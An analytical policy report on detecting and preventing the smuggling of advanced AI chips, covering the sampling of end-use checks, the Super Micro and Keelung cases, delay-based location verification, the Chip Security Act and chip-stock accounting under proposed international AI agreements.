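The formula does not include the total number of declarations, so 300 random checks are as informative about ten million declarations as about a hundred thousand, as long as the sample is a small part of the whole. The small percentage of exports that BIS checks is therefore not a problem in itself. If its 642 verifications had been random and no deception had worked, they would have had a 99.8% chance of finding at least one violation at a violation rate of 1%.

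If one per cent of the 9.35 million exports were illicit, or about 93,500, then 642 random checks would have caught about six. That is far too few to stop smuggling, but enough to learn a lot about whether declarations are reliable.

BIS targets its checks, which should find more violations per visit than random checks would, but it learns nothing about the shipments that nobody suspected. It could reserve a tenth of its visits, about 150 a year, for shipments chosen at random to begin to estimate how common violations are. For AI chips, this would help replace the guesses about the detection rate on which the smuggling estimates depend.

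The number of checks needed falls quickly as cheating becomes more common. If a tenth of declarations were false, 29 random checks would give a 95% chance of finding one, assuming inspectors recognized every false declaration they checked. If they recognized only 20% of them, it would take about 150 checks. Either number is well within BIS's capacity, so for AI chips the quality of each check probably matters more than the number of checks.

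### The inspections in the Super Micro case

If prosecutors are right, inspectors can count thousands of servers and still miss a deception. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers*, describes two audits of Company-1, the buyer in Southeast Asia. In late 2024 Steven Chang, the manager in Taiwan, allegedly had a "friendly" Super Micro employee carry out the first. A stricter audit in August 2025 recorded 2,107 servers in three warehouses, but prosecutors say the defendants had replaced servers already sent to China with non-working replicas.

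Accounts of the indictment differ on the number of replicas. Gerut reports hundreds at the August audit, while the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* refers to thousands in the scheme as a whole. It is therefore unclear how many of the 2,107 were real.

Better replicas may not have mattered much. According to the indictment, Super Micro's compliance worker was away from the site during the August audit, enjoying entertainment the buyer had paid for. Co-founder Wally Liaw allegedly placed more orders within days of hearing the result.

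A BIS officer visited in December 2025 for a post-shipment verification. Freifeld reports that, according to the indictment, the defendants reused some of the same replicas, and Willy Sun, the outside broker, made false statements to the officer. It is unclear whether the officer believed him. Prosecutors filed the indictment three months later, so investigators may already have been suspicious when the officer arrived.

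The known evidence of the deception comes from outside the inspections. Surveillance cameras recorded people preparing for the December visit, and the defendants discussed the August audit in messages that prosecutors now have. The operation was also vulnerable because of its size. Sun allegedly estimated that it would need about 100 people, any of whom could have exposed it.

The case also shows how easy it is to misuse the sampling formula. An auditor's count of 2,107 servers is closer to a single check with a low q than to 2,107 independent checks, because someone who accepts the first replica will probably accept all the others.

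A smaller but more thorough inspection would have been better. If a tenth of the servers at a site were replicas, an inspector who switched on 30 servers chosen at random would have a 96% chance of finding at least one replica. Servers are difficult to switch on in a warehouse because they need a lot of power and cooling, but an inspector could have a few taken to a working data centre.

A simpler question was why 2,107 of the servers that Company-1 had supposedly bought for its own use were in warehouses. AI servers are expensive and lose value quickly, so an honest buyer would want to install them soon. Delays in building a data centre could explain the storage, but they would also give the inspector a reason to visit the building site.

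### The site checks in Taiwan

In the Keelung case, prosecutors allege that staff falsely reported the seller's site check as done, according to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026). Anyone buying more than eight high-end AI servers has to accept a visit from company staff, according to a prosecutors' document cited in AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026), and this order was for 130. Forged documents gave a facility in Taiwan as the location of all 130 servers.

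The prosecutors called an Nvidia manager surnamed Chang the "key figure" who authorised the release of the chips. They are seeking the maximum sentence of five years for him and three others.

Taiwanese customs officers noticed irregularities in a shipment of 56 of the servers and held it, according to 何 (2026), *輝達高階經理與美超微員工涉走私AI伺服器至中國 台灣檢方起訴九人*, a Taiwanese news report. This is one of the few known cases in which a border check recovered a large number of advanced AI chips, and the officers did not rely on the seller's staff for information. The other 74 servers reached China: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong.

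### What an inspector can check

Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of on-site inspections as high, despite the Super Micro case, but they recommend much more than a count. Before the visit, the company should send its licence, end-use statement, receiving logs, a floor plan of the racks and a list of serial numbers. It should also name the people who will meet the inspectors. On arrival, the inspectors should:

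- confirm the identity of those people
- match a random sample of serial numbers to the list
- test whether the equipment works
- look for signs that someone has tampered with the labels

They should then file photographs with the time and location attached, so that a later inspector can compare them.

These are proposals, and BIS has not announced that it follows all of them. Several directly address the Super Micro allegations. Testing the equipment is probably the most valuable, because serial numbers can be forged. For stronger proof, Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking a running chip's identity using its built-in cryptographic key, a test that a replica could not pass.

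The inspector also needs a list of current stock from someone other than the buyer, which BIS seldom has. A visit can still be useful without one. Avellar and Grunewald point out that if a company has bought far more chips than its building could hold, an inspector can tell that something is wrong without checking serial numbers.

Video inspections are cheaper. Either staff at the data centre carry a camera and follow an auditor's instructions, or the auditor watches through fixed cameras. Avellar and Grunewald rate both methods as medium, mainly because AI can now generate convincing live video. An auditor can make faking harder by asking for something unexpected, such as opening a particular rack. But the auditor cannot touch the equipment, so video would be a poor way to detect replicas.

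They rate another idea, the random return request, as high. BIS would choose serial numbers at random and give the owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate, where staff would examine and return them. This should cause little disruption, since data centres already replace faulty chips. One American supercomputing centre physically replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 A100s and H100s each year.

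Return requests would be effective against a large diversion. If 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 imported GPUs had left its sites, a request for ten random serial numbers would have had a 99% chance of including at least one of the missing chips. The company would then have had to find that chip in someone else's data centre and return it within two days, which is possible but difficult to do repeatedly.

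The method requires a register of serial numbers and owners, which BIS does not have. It also cannot find a chip that nobody registered. Inspections that cover only declared sites have the same limitation. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors in Iraq concentrated on declared nuclear facilities and missed a secret weapons programme. The agency later began to consider a broader range of information about each country.

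### Inspections by Nvidia

Nvidia has more staff and money than BIS and knows its own products better. In July 2026, after pressure from Washington, it reportedly sent field inspectors to customers in Asia, phoned others to check that they were genuine businesses, and cut its list of authorised buyers (Morales 2026, *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*). A phone call is weak evidence, as the eMagin case showed, but removing a buyer from the list at least makes its next purchase harder.

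By October, American officials had reportedly identified gaps in Nvidia's customer checks (Dent, 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*). On 30 November the company announced that it would continue to visit customers after delivery to confirm that chips were at their authorised sites. It also created the post of chief compliance officer and a team to assess national-security risks, according to a South Korean news report (박, 2026, *엔비디아, 中 AI칩 우회로 차단…"위치 확인 의무화*). Cloud companies outside the US will also have to use Nvidia's location software, according to Martin (2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

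Nvidia's weaknesses as an inspector are its financial interest in its customers and its lack of legal power to search a building. It can stop selling to a customer that won't open boxes, as it says it did with Megaspeed, but it cannot seize the servers or prevent other companies from supplying more.

In November 2026, Megaspeed said that it had cooperated with US inspectors and had arranged for an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that the census is supposed to account for all the restricted GPUs. How much the census proves will depend on whether the lawyers check the racks only against Megaspeed's own records or also against server builders' serial numbers and import records from Malaysia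 and Indonesia.

On 23 November, 11 days after CNA reported on the census, the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed and a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba to an export-control list without waiting for the result.

### Checks and holds that stopped a sale

Checks before delivery have some clearer successes. In the best example, English, Kelly and Zheng tried to buy servers through companies in Thailand, but the attempt failed after the chip maker could not verify the end user. Nvidia told the trade publication CRN that the would-be smugglers "did not receive GPUs from us" (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). This is the company's own account, and it does not rule out purchases from other sellers.

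Timing probably explains much of the difference. Before a sale, the buyer has to convince the seller, who can otherwise keep the goods. An inspector who visits after delivery has to prove that something is wrong, often in a building the buyer controls, and the chips may already be in China.

A hold on shipments works only if the people who want the sale cannot lift it. Company-1 was Super Micro's 11th-largest customer in fiscal year 2024, buying $99.7 million of its products, and its orders then grew enormously. Liaw, who is accused of trying to get the compliance team's holds removed, was the senior vice president for business development, as Nonpro Archive notes. Requiring the seller to tell BIS about every hold, and who lifted it, would make such pressure riskier.

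In late November 2026 Nvidia reportedly went further and blocked shipments to Southeast Asia (Bonifacic, 2026, *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*). A general halt doesn't depend on judging individual buyers, so a buyer can't get around it with a false lease or a staged warehouse. But it also stops honest customers from getting their chips, and Nvidia is unlikely to keep it up for long in a region where it sells so much.

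The licence rule that took effect on 19 November lets BIS intervene more selectively. When a company in Malaysia or Singapore without an American parent wants AI chips, BIS can now send an officer to see its data centre before approving the export. Before the rule, BIS's main opportunity to inspect came after the chips had arrived.

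## Checks on a chip's location after delivery

A visit before export shows BIS where a buyer plans to install its chips, but it doesn't stop the buyer from moving them later. An end-use statement that was accurate when signed can be out of date within a week. Inspectors can return, but rarely often enough to notice quickly that chips have moved. Several newer proposals would make the owner prove every few days or weeks, usually without a visit, that a chip is still at its declared site.

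### Measuring distance by delay

Delay-based location verification, also known as ping-based verification, has received most of the attention. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues for it.

A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret cryptographic key that its maker stored in the hardware, then sends back the signed number. The server checks the signature to confirm which chip replied and records how long the exchange took. The number is different every time, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

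Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to travel to the chip and back, so a chip that replies after t milliseconds is at most about 100t km from the landmark. A reply after 3 ms, for instance, puts the chip within about 300 km. The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables don't run straight and the network equipment and the chip add delay.

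Advanced AI chips already contain suitable keys. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, they also have the hardware to communicate with the landmarks, so their makers would only need to issue a firmware update.

### A site in Malaysia and a site in China

Suppose a company declares that its chips are in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, but has secretly sent some of them to Shenzhen in southern China. The reply times in this table are invented but realistic for the distances.

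| Landmark | Reply from Johor | Chip must be within | Reply from Shenzhen | Chip must be within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 2 ms | 200 km | 38 ms | 3,800 km |
| Kuala Lumpur | 6 ms | 600 km | 40 ms | 4,000 km |
| Bangkok | 25 ms | 2,500 km | 30 ms | 3,000 km |
| Hong Kong | 40 ms | 4,000 km | 2 ms | 200 km |

The chip in Johor replies to the Singapore landmark in 2 ms, so it cannot be in mainland China or Hainan, which are more than 1,800 km away, whatever the other landmarks measure. It could still be in Singapore or on a nearby Indonesian island. A landmark in Johor would narrow this down.

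The three landmarks in Southeast Asia can't show that the other chip is in Shenzhen, because Johor and Shenzhen both lie within all three circles. The slow replies mean only that the chip's presence in Johor is unconfirmed. A landmark in Hong Kong would reveal that the chip is nearby, but a smuggler could block that server or hold back the replies to it.

Delay-based verification is much better at confirming a declared location than at finding a smuggled chip. That suits a declaration regime, because the owner has already said where the chip should be and has to explain if it replies too slowly.

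The method cannot identify a specific building. Every millisecond of unexplained delay adds 100 km to the radius. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) put the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Kohls and colleagues (2022) had earlier reported a median error of under 100 km for such estimates, so up to half of the errors could have exceeded 100 km. Either figure is precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from China. But the centres of Johor Bahru and Singapore are only about 25 km apart, so a server could cross the border between them without clearly changing the measurements.

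### How to cheat the measurement

A smuggler can easily make a chip look farther away by delaying its replies or sending them along a roundabout route. Making it look nearer is much harder, because the signal would have to travel faster than light does in fibre. A relay in Johor wouldn't help a company whose chips are in Shenzhen, because the relay would have to pass the challenge on to Shenzhen and wait for the signed reply.

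Avellar and Grunewald caution that evaders could reduce the delay with high-speed connections or dark fibre (spare cable that carries no ordinary traffic). If the system estimates distances from typical internet delays, a chip in Shenzhen might cut its delay to Singapore from the normal 38 ms to 30 ms and appear closer than it is. This trick doesn't work against a system that applies the physical limit. To be strict, though, the limit should use the speed of light in air, about 300 km per millisecond, because radio links are nearly that fast. A chip that replies in t ms would then be within 150t km, and any reply to Singapore in under 12 ms would still rule out the Chinese mainland.

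The method also assumes that the key has never left the chip. If someone extracts it, a computer in Johor can sign replies on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen, and the measured distance will be that of the computer. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that adversaries with physical access could do this, and a smuggler has that access for as long as necessary. They propose identifying each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests, and telling apart millions of chips in data centres around the world is much harder.

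The landmarks are another weak point, because anyone who controls one can report false times. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a dense network of landmarks near countries with a high risk of diversion, and a register of where each chip should be.

### Chips that cannot reply

A chip can reply only when it is installed, switched on and connected to a network, so delay-based checks cannot locate chips in transit or in a warehouse, where most of the diversion in the known cases seems to have happened. If the allegations in the Super Micro case are true, the smugglers repacked the servers and sent them to China before the declared buyer used them, so there would have been no earlier location to compare with the one in China.

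A deadline for each chip's first reply would help. If BIS had required every chip to report from its declared site within 90 days of delivery, the servers that smugglers allegedly diverted in April and May 2025 would have been overdue by mid-August, seven months before prosecutors filed charges. The replicas in the warehouses could not have signed a challenge in their place. Missing the deadline should lead to an inspection rather than a penalty, because an honest buyer whose data centre was behind schedule would have missed it too.

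If an installed chip doesn't respond to a location check, it may have been moved, but it may also be switched off for repairs or be in one of the military or government data centres that have no outside connection. A chip at the correct address can still be doing all its work for a customer in China. Finding out who uses it requires records from the company that rents it out.

### Video checks

Of the two kinds of video inspection described earlier, fixed cameras have a long history in arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses cameras in tamper-evident housings to watch nuclear material, and UN inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at missile engine test stands.

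To guard against AI-generated pictures, Avellar and Grunewald would give each camera a cryptographic certificate that identifies it. Each camera would also add the time and its position to the footage, and be in view of at least one other camera. The auditor would control the encrypted connection. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest using a system from nuclear verification that combines cameras with laser scanners, so that anyone faking the picture would have to fool both kinds of sensor at once.

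In a walkthrough, staff carry a camera through the site. This avoids the cost of installing fixed equipment and suits sites where fixed cameras are impractical. Staff might hold up a code the auditor has just sent to show that the video is live. Like fixed cameras, a walkthrough would be poor at exposing replicas.

### Requests to return a chip

Under the random return requests described earlier, owners would have a day or two to deliver the chosen chips to a US embassy or similar office.

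Repeated requests can find fairly small diversions. If a company has lost 5% of its chips, ten random requests have a 40% chance of including a missing one. With ten requests a month for a year, the chance rises to 99.8%.

The burden would depend on the owner's size. At the 0.45% annual replacement rate mentioned earlier, a company with 100,000 chips already replaces about 450 a year, and 120 requests would add roughly a quarter to that. A company with 1,000 chips replaces four or five, so 120 requests a year would be a serious burden, even if BIS lent it substitutes from a reserve stock, as Avellar and Grunewald propose.

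The embassy must also check that it has received the right chip. A smuggler could remove the identifier from one chip and attach it to another, or send a replica. Embassy staff would need training and secure storage, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. They would also require owners to use a well-known courier, which would make it harder to send the chip from somewhere else.

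### Trackers in shipments

US authorities have hidden location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips, according to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, which summarised an August 2025 report based on two people with direct knowledge. The authorities tracked only selected shipments under investigation. Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments* says the trackers can help build cases against the people involved.

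A tracker works in transit and in storage, where delay-based checks don't. However, officials have to suspect a shipment before they can put a tracker in it, and the device reports only its own position, so a smuggler who finds it can leave it behind. The public accounts don't say how many shipments were tracked or how many diversions the trackers exposed, so we can't tell how well they have worked.

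### Two assessments that disagree

Avellar and Grunewald first published their ratings of these methods in August 2026. In September CSET published a competing assessment, which asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise, one of its authors, summarised the results in an interview with Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

| Method | Effectiveness, according to Avellar and Grunewald | Access needed, according to Avellar and Grunewald | Meets all four CSET criteria |
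|---|---|---|---|
| Delay-based verification | High | Not invasive | Yes |
| Random return requests | High | Relatively invasive | No |
| Fixed video cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only | No |
| Directed video walkthroughs | Medium | Relatively invasive | No |
| On-site inspections | High | Invasive | Yes |

A "high" rating means that even well-resourced buyers with links to a state would find the method difficult to evade. Like the ratings of customer checks, these ratings are judgements, not field results. No one has used return requests or delay-based checks to enforce export controls at any scale.

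The sharpest disagreement is about sending chips in for inspection. CSET considers this not secure enough, probably largely because someone could swap labels or send replicas. The method would be more secure if the embassy switched on each chip and checked its signature, but it would also be slower and more expensive.

CSET also rejected satellite positioning (GPS) and methods that infer a chip's location from the networks it connects to. GPS is more precise than timing messages, but its signals barely penetrate buildings, and a nearby transmitter can fake them.

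CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare delay-based checks with physical inspections, and inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar in any of them. This result depends on the model's assumptions about how smugglers would respond. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) recommends delay-based verification, with inspections to follow up leads, and warns that the shortcomings of location checks have received too little attention.

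### What has been tried

There is little public evidence from actual tests. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version of delay-based verification has worked on Nvidia's H100, but they give no error rate. A prototype can show that a chip is able to sign and return a challenge, but not how often the system would raise a false alarm across thousands of data centres with ordinary network faults.

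False alarms could matter more than the cost of the technology. Avellar and Grunewald, using figures from the earlier IAPS paper, estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmarks $2.5–12.5 million a year. Even the higher figure is the price of only about 310 H100s at $40,000 each. But if the system covered a million chips and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 each year, BIS would have 1,000 false leads a year, compared with the roughly 1,500 end-use checks of all kinds it has been doing annually. Many of the flagged chips would share a site, which would reduce the number of visits.

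The largest system in use is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, optional software that the company announced in December 2025. It lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could show which country the chips were in. At the time, Nvidia would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

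A year later Nvidia presented Fleet Intelligence as an anti-smuggling measure. In early November 2026 Nvidia was reportedly making cloud companies in Southeast Asia join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November it extended the requirement to use Fleet Intelligence to all "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the US, but gave no start date.

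Fleet Intelligence uses communication delays and server operating data, and it covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Megaspeed alone imported more GPUs than that. If all 100,000 were B200s, they would equal about 250,000 H100e, or roughly 1% of the world's AI computing power.

The new requirement should make it riskier for a neocloud to move chips it has already installed. It would not cover a trader who claims to be buying for another kind of business, and a smuggler who diverts servers before installation has no reason to run the software. Nvidia could notice these chips only by keeping a list of every GPU that ought to be reporting. Its count of Megaspeed's purchases was reportedly 50,000 chips too low, so it could not rely on its own sales records for that list.

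### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of location check. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. His version required "chip security mechanisms" before export and obliged exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version unanimously in March 2026.

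The committee's text gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill becomes law to require a mechanism for chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a destination of concern, as far as practicable and with techniques feasible when the law takes effect. The wording appears to leave out chips already installed abroad, unless someone transfers them again.

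The Chip Security Act doesn't require delay-based verification, despite its reputation as a tracking bill. The verification mechanism could also be a facility inspection or a company's own attestation, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). An attestation without an outside check would be another paper declaration, with the same weaknesses as an end-use statement. A dishonest company could also prepare for inspections, because the bill calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be random or at short notice (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026).

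On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that this was the last approval the measures needed from congressional leaders. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, wrote on 5 December that three export-control measures were likely to pass by the end of the year. The Chip Security Act was not yet law at that point, but if it passes in December with the committee's deadline, the Commerce Department will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

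### The objections and the replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him in private technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible, but it is still fair to call them untested against determined smugglers.

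Nvidia's public position on security has been "no backdoors, no kill switches, no spyware". Any new function that accepts messages from outside gives hackers another target, and a flaw could affect every chip with the same firmware. Supporters reply that the function can be very small, and Avellar and Grunewald would give it only a limited interface with the rest of the chip. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says the function would reveal a chip's approximate region but nothing about the models or data it is processing.

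The worry about kill switches is harder to dismiss. Timing a chip's reply doesn't let anyone disable it, but the IAPS paper that promoted the idea also discussed adding on-chip mechanisms that could one day let regulators remotely lock or slow down chips in restricted places. A foreign government buying thousands of American chips might reasonably want a guarantee that a location check won't become a way to control them.

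On privacy, the CAIS Action Fund argues that operators already record each GPU's power use and temperature, and that location checks would collect far less than chip companies already gather about their customers. This is persuasive for most commercial data centres, since their addresses are hardly secret. Military users and others with isolated networks have better reasons to object, but the CAIS Action Fund notes that they could choose on-site audits instead.

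Critics also expect lost sales. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, argued for a defence bill without measures that would harm the American AI chip industry. Foreign buyers might prefer a Chinese chip that doesn't report its location to Washington. No public evidence shows how many would. Nvidia has already accepted some of this risk by imposing its software on neoclouds. A law would at least bind its American competitors too, so customers could not avoid the checks by switching to another American supplier.

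Nvidia's choice of system suggests that it would also prefer to run the checks itself. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS operate the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest, and that a single body keep track of where each chip should be, however often it changes hands. Nvidia's new compliance chief will report to Jensen Huang and the board, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. McGuire thinks the Megaspeed affair illustrates the risks of leaving export enforcement to private companies. Unlike Nvidia, an independent operator would not depend on further sales to a customer whose chips had stopped responding.

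## From export controls to declared chip stocks under an agreement

A location check can only cover registered chips, and the US has no register of who owns each AI chip. Several researchers have proposed international agreements in which states would compile such registers and let other states check them. The smuggling evidence helps in judging these proposals, although it comes from export controls, which give governments much weaker powers than the agreements would.

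### Who would declare what

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines how inspectors check nuclear treaties and describes a similar system for AI chips. Baker wanted to show that suitable methods exist, and did not recommend the system as policy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) survey verification methods more broadly.

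The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop work towards superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not yet exist.

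| Proposal | Who declares | What they declare | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | States | Each advanced AI chip's location, specifications and unique identifier; the machines that make such chips | An international organisation |
| Scher and Thiergart | States, drawing on chip owners and data-centre operators | Data centres with AI chips, the number of chips and their owners | A central registry open to foreign inspectors |
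| Baker and colleagues | Users of thousands of AI chips | The models, data and code they run | Other states, preferably through technology that keeps the content confidential |
| Scher and colleagues | States | Every cluster above 16 H100e: location, chip types, quantities, serial numbers and connections | A new "Coalition Technical Body" |

Under the draft treaty, each state would have 120 days to submit its register and would then update it at least every 90 days. It would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, even within its own borders, and wait for approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until the technical body certified its destruction, so that nobody could hide a chip by reporting it as scrap. Companies could keep their chips but would have to house every cluster above the threshold in a monitored building.

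The threshold of 16 H100e is low enough that many universities and small companies would reach it, though few private individuals would, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. According to the treaty's appendix, the search for clusters of 16 to 100 H100e is expected to take up to two years, so the register would probably still be incomplete after 120 days.

### How inspectors would look for undeclared chips

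Baker starts with the ways a chip could reach an undeclared site. A factory could report less than it made. To detect that, inspectors could install counters on the machines, compare output with purchases of materials, and check what leaves the factory. A state could also build a secret factory, which satellites or the sales records of equipment makers might reveal. If an owner moved chips out of a declared data centre, inspectors could ask to see a random sample of serial numbers. If a recycling plant only pretended to melt chips down, an inspector in the room would notice.

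Inspectors could also look for the chips at their destination. Baker suggests using satellite images, records of who buys data-centre equipment, and challenge inspections, which are visits to suspicious, undeclared sites. Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into following chips from the factory, because the world has tens of thousands of data centres but fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced chips. Developers are also learning to train a model across several sites, so a group of small data centres could do the work of a large one.

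Baker and colleagues treat hidden data centres as a separate problem from misuse of declared ones. Three of their methods need little new technology: programmes to protect and reward whistleblowers, staff interviews, and ordinary intelligence work. They are unsure how well whistleblowing would work, because that depends on how many people take part in the cheating and how loyal they are.

Scher and colleagues add several methods that resemble today's enforcement against smugglers, including sting operations, black-market monitoring, and the use of several years of sales records from chip and server makers. They also suggest paying owners to hand in chips. They expect sales records to be very useful to foreign inspectors at every cluster size down to 16 H100e, but satellites would work well only for clusters of 10,000 H100e or more.

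### A stock account for chips

Nuclear inspectors check a plant's declarations with a simple sum:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of uranium, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg, it should have 110 kg left. If inspectors find 108 kg, then 2 kg is unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen it, or the scales may have been slightly wrong.

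For a country's AI chips, the equivalent is:

unaccounted-for chips = opening stock + chips made + imports − exports − certified scrap − closing stock

| Invented account for one country | H100e |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 1,000,000 |
| Chips made during the year | + 200,000 |
| Imports | + 300,000 |
| Exports | − 50,000 |
| Certified scrap | − 20,000 |
| Stock that should be there | 1,430,000 |
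| Closing stock that inspectors confirmed | 1,400,000 |
| Unaccounted for | 30,000 |

The 30,000 H100e could be at home or abroad. If smugglers took them to a second country, that country's account would still balance, because the chips would appear in neither its imports nor its closing stock. The gap would appear in the account of the country where the chips were last declared. The figure of 50,000 missing Megaspeed GPUs came from a similar calculation, which could not show whether any of them had gone to China.

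One large advantage of chips over uranium in such an account is that they are separate objects with serial numbers. A plant that handles uranium as powder or liquid has to weigh and sample it, so some error is unavoidable. The number of unaccounted-for chips should be zero, and an inspector who finds a gap can list exactly which chips are missing.

Delays between sale and installation would cause more trouble. Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but that only about 16 million were operating, assuming installation takes one quarter. The other 4 million were in factories, lorries, warehouses and unfinished data centres. That is six times Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips, so ordinary delays would hide the smuggling in an account that compared sales with installed chips.

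An agreement would need everyone to count their chips on the same date and to declare chips in transit and in storage separately. Baker would limit how long a chip could spend in transit. He also suggests that sites keep each chip for a minimum period before sending it on, so that they could not explain missing chips by telling an inspector they had just left.

### What a 1% error could hide

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) have been smuggled. That is about 3% of the world's stock, which implies a total of about 22 million. If the declared totals were wrong by 1%, about 220,000 H100e could be missing without anyone noticing.

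The draft treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, somewhat fewer than the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. The next table combines the stock of 22 million with Scher and colleagues' training times, which assume 8-bit calculations at half the chips' peak speed.

| Cluster size | Time to reach the banned amount of training | Share of world stock | Clusters that 220,000 H100e could supply |
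|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 2.8 hours | 0.45% | 2 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 0.045% | 22 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 0.0045% | 220 |
| 100 | 117 days | 0.00045% | 2,200 |
| 16 | 2 years | 0.00007% | 13,750 |

Even if the declared totals were accurate to 0.1%, the error could hide two clusters of 10,000 H100e, each able to exceed the limit in little more than a day. Declared totals could reveal smuggling on the scale of the past few years, but they are far too coarse to verify compliance with a treaty limit this low, which would require tracking individual chips.

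The same percentage error would also hide different amounts in different countries. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which draws on customs records, 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10% in China. If those shares apply to a stock of 22 million H100e, a 1% error in each country's count would hide about 158,000 H100e in the US and 22,000 in China. Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask the US to count its chips more accurately than China does.

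Such an account may be possible because a few companies own most of the chips. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If auditors could make those five companies' records nearly perfect, almost all the remaining error would lie in the other 29%, or about 6.4 million H100 equivalents.

The task also gets harder each year. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the total sold would grow from 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 to roughly 50 million at the end of 2026, and a 1% error would then leave 500,000 H100e unaccounted for.

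### The first declaration

A stock account detects changes after the opening date. If a state leaves chips out of its first declaration and never mentions them later, its account will balance every year.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect that a census based on chip makers' records would find the great majority of existing chips fairly easily. They doubt that it could find every chip or prove that no government had a secret data centre, because a government might make companies falsify their records. This concern applies to the US as well as China. Chinese inspectors would depend heavily on the records of Nvidia, an American company whose count of one customer's chips was reportedly 50,000 too low.

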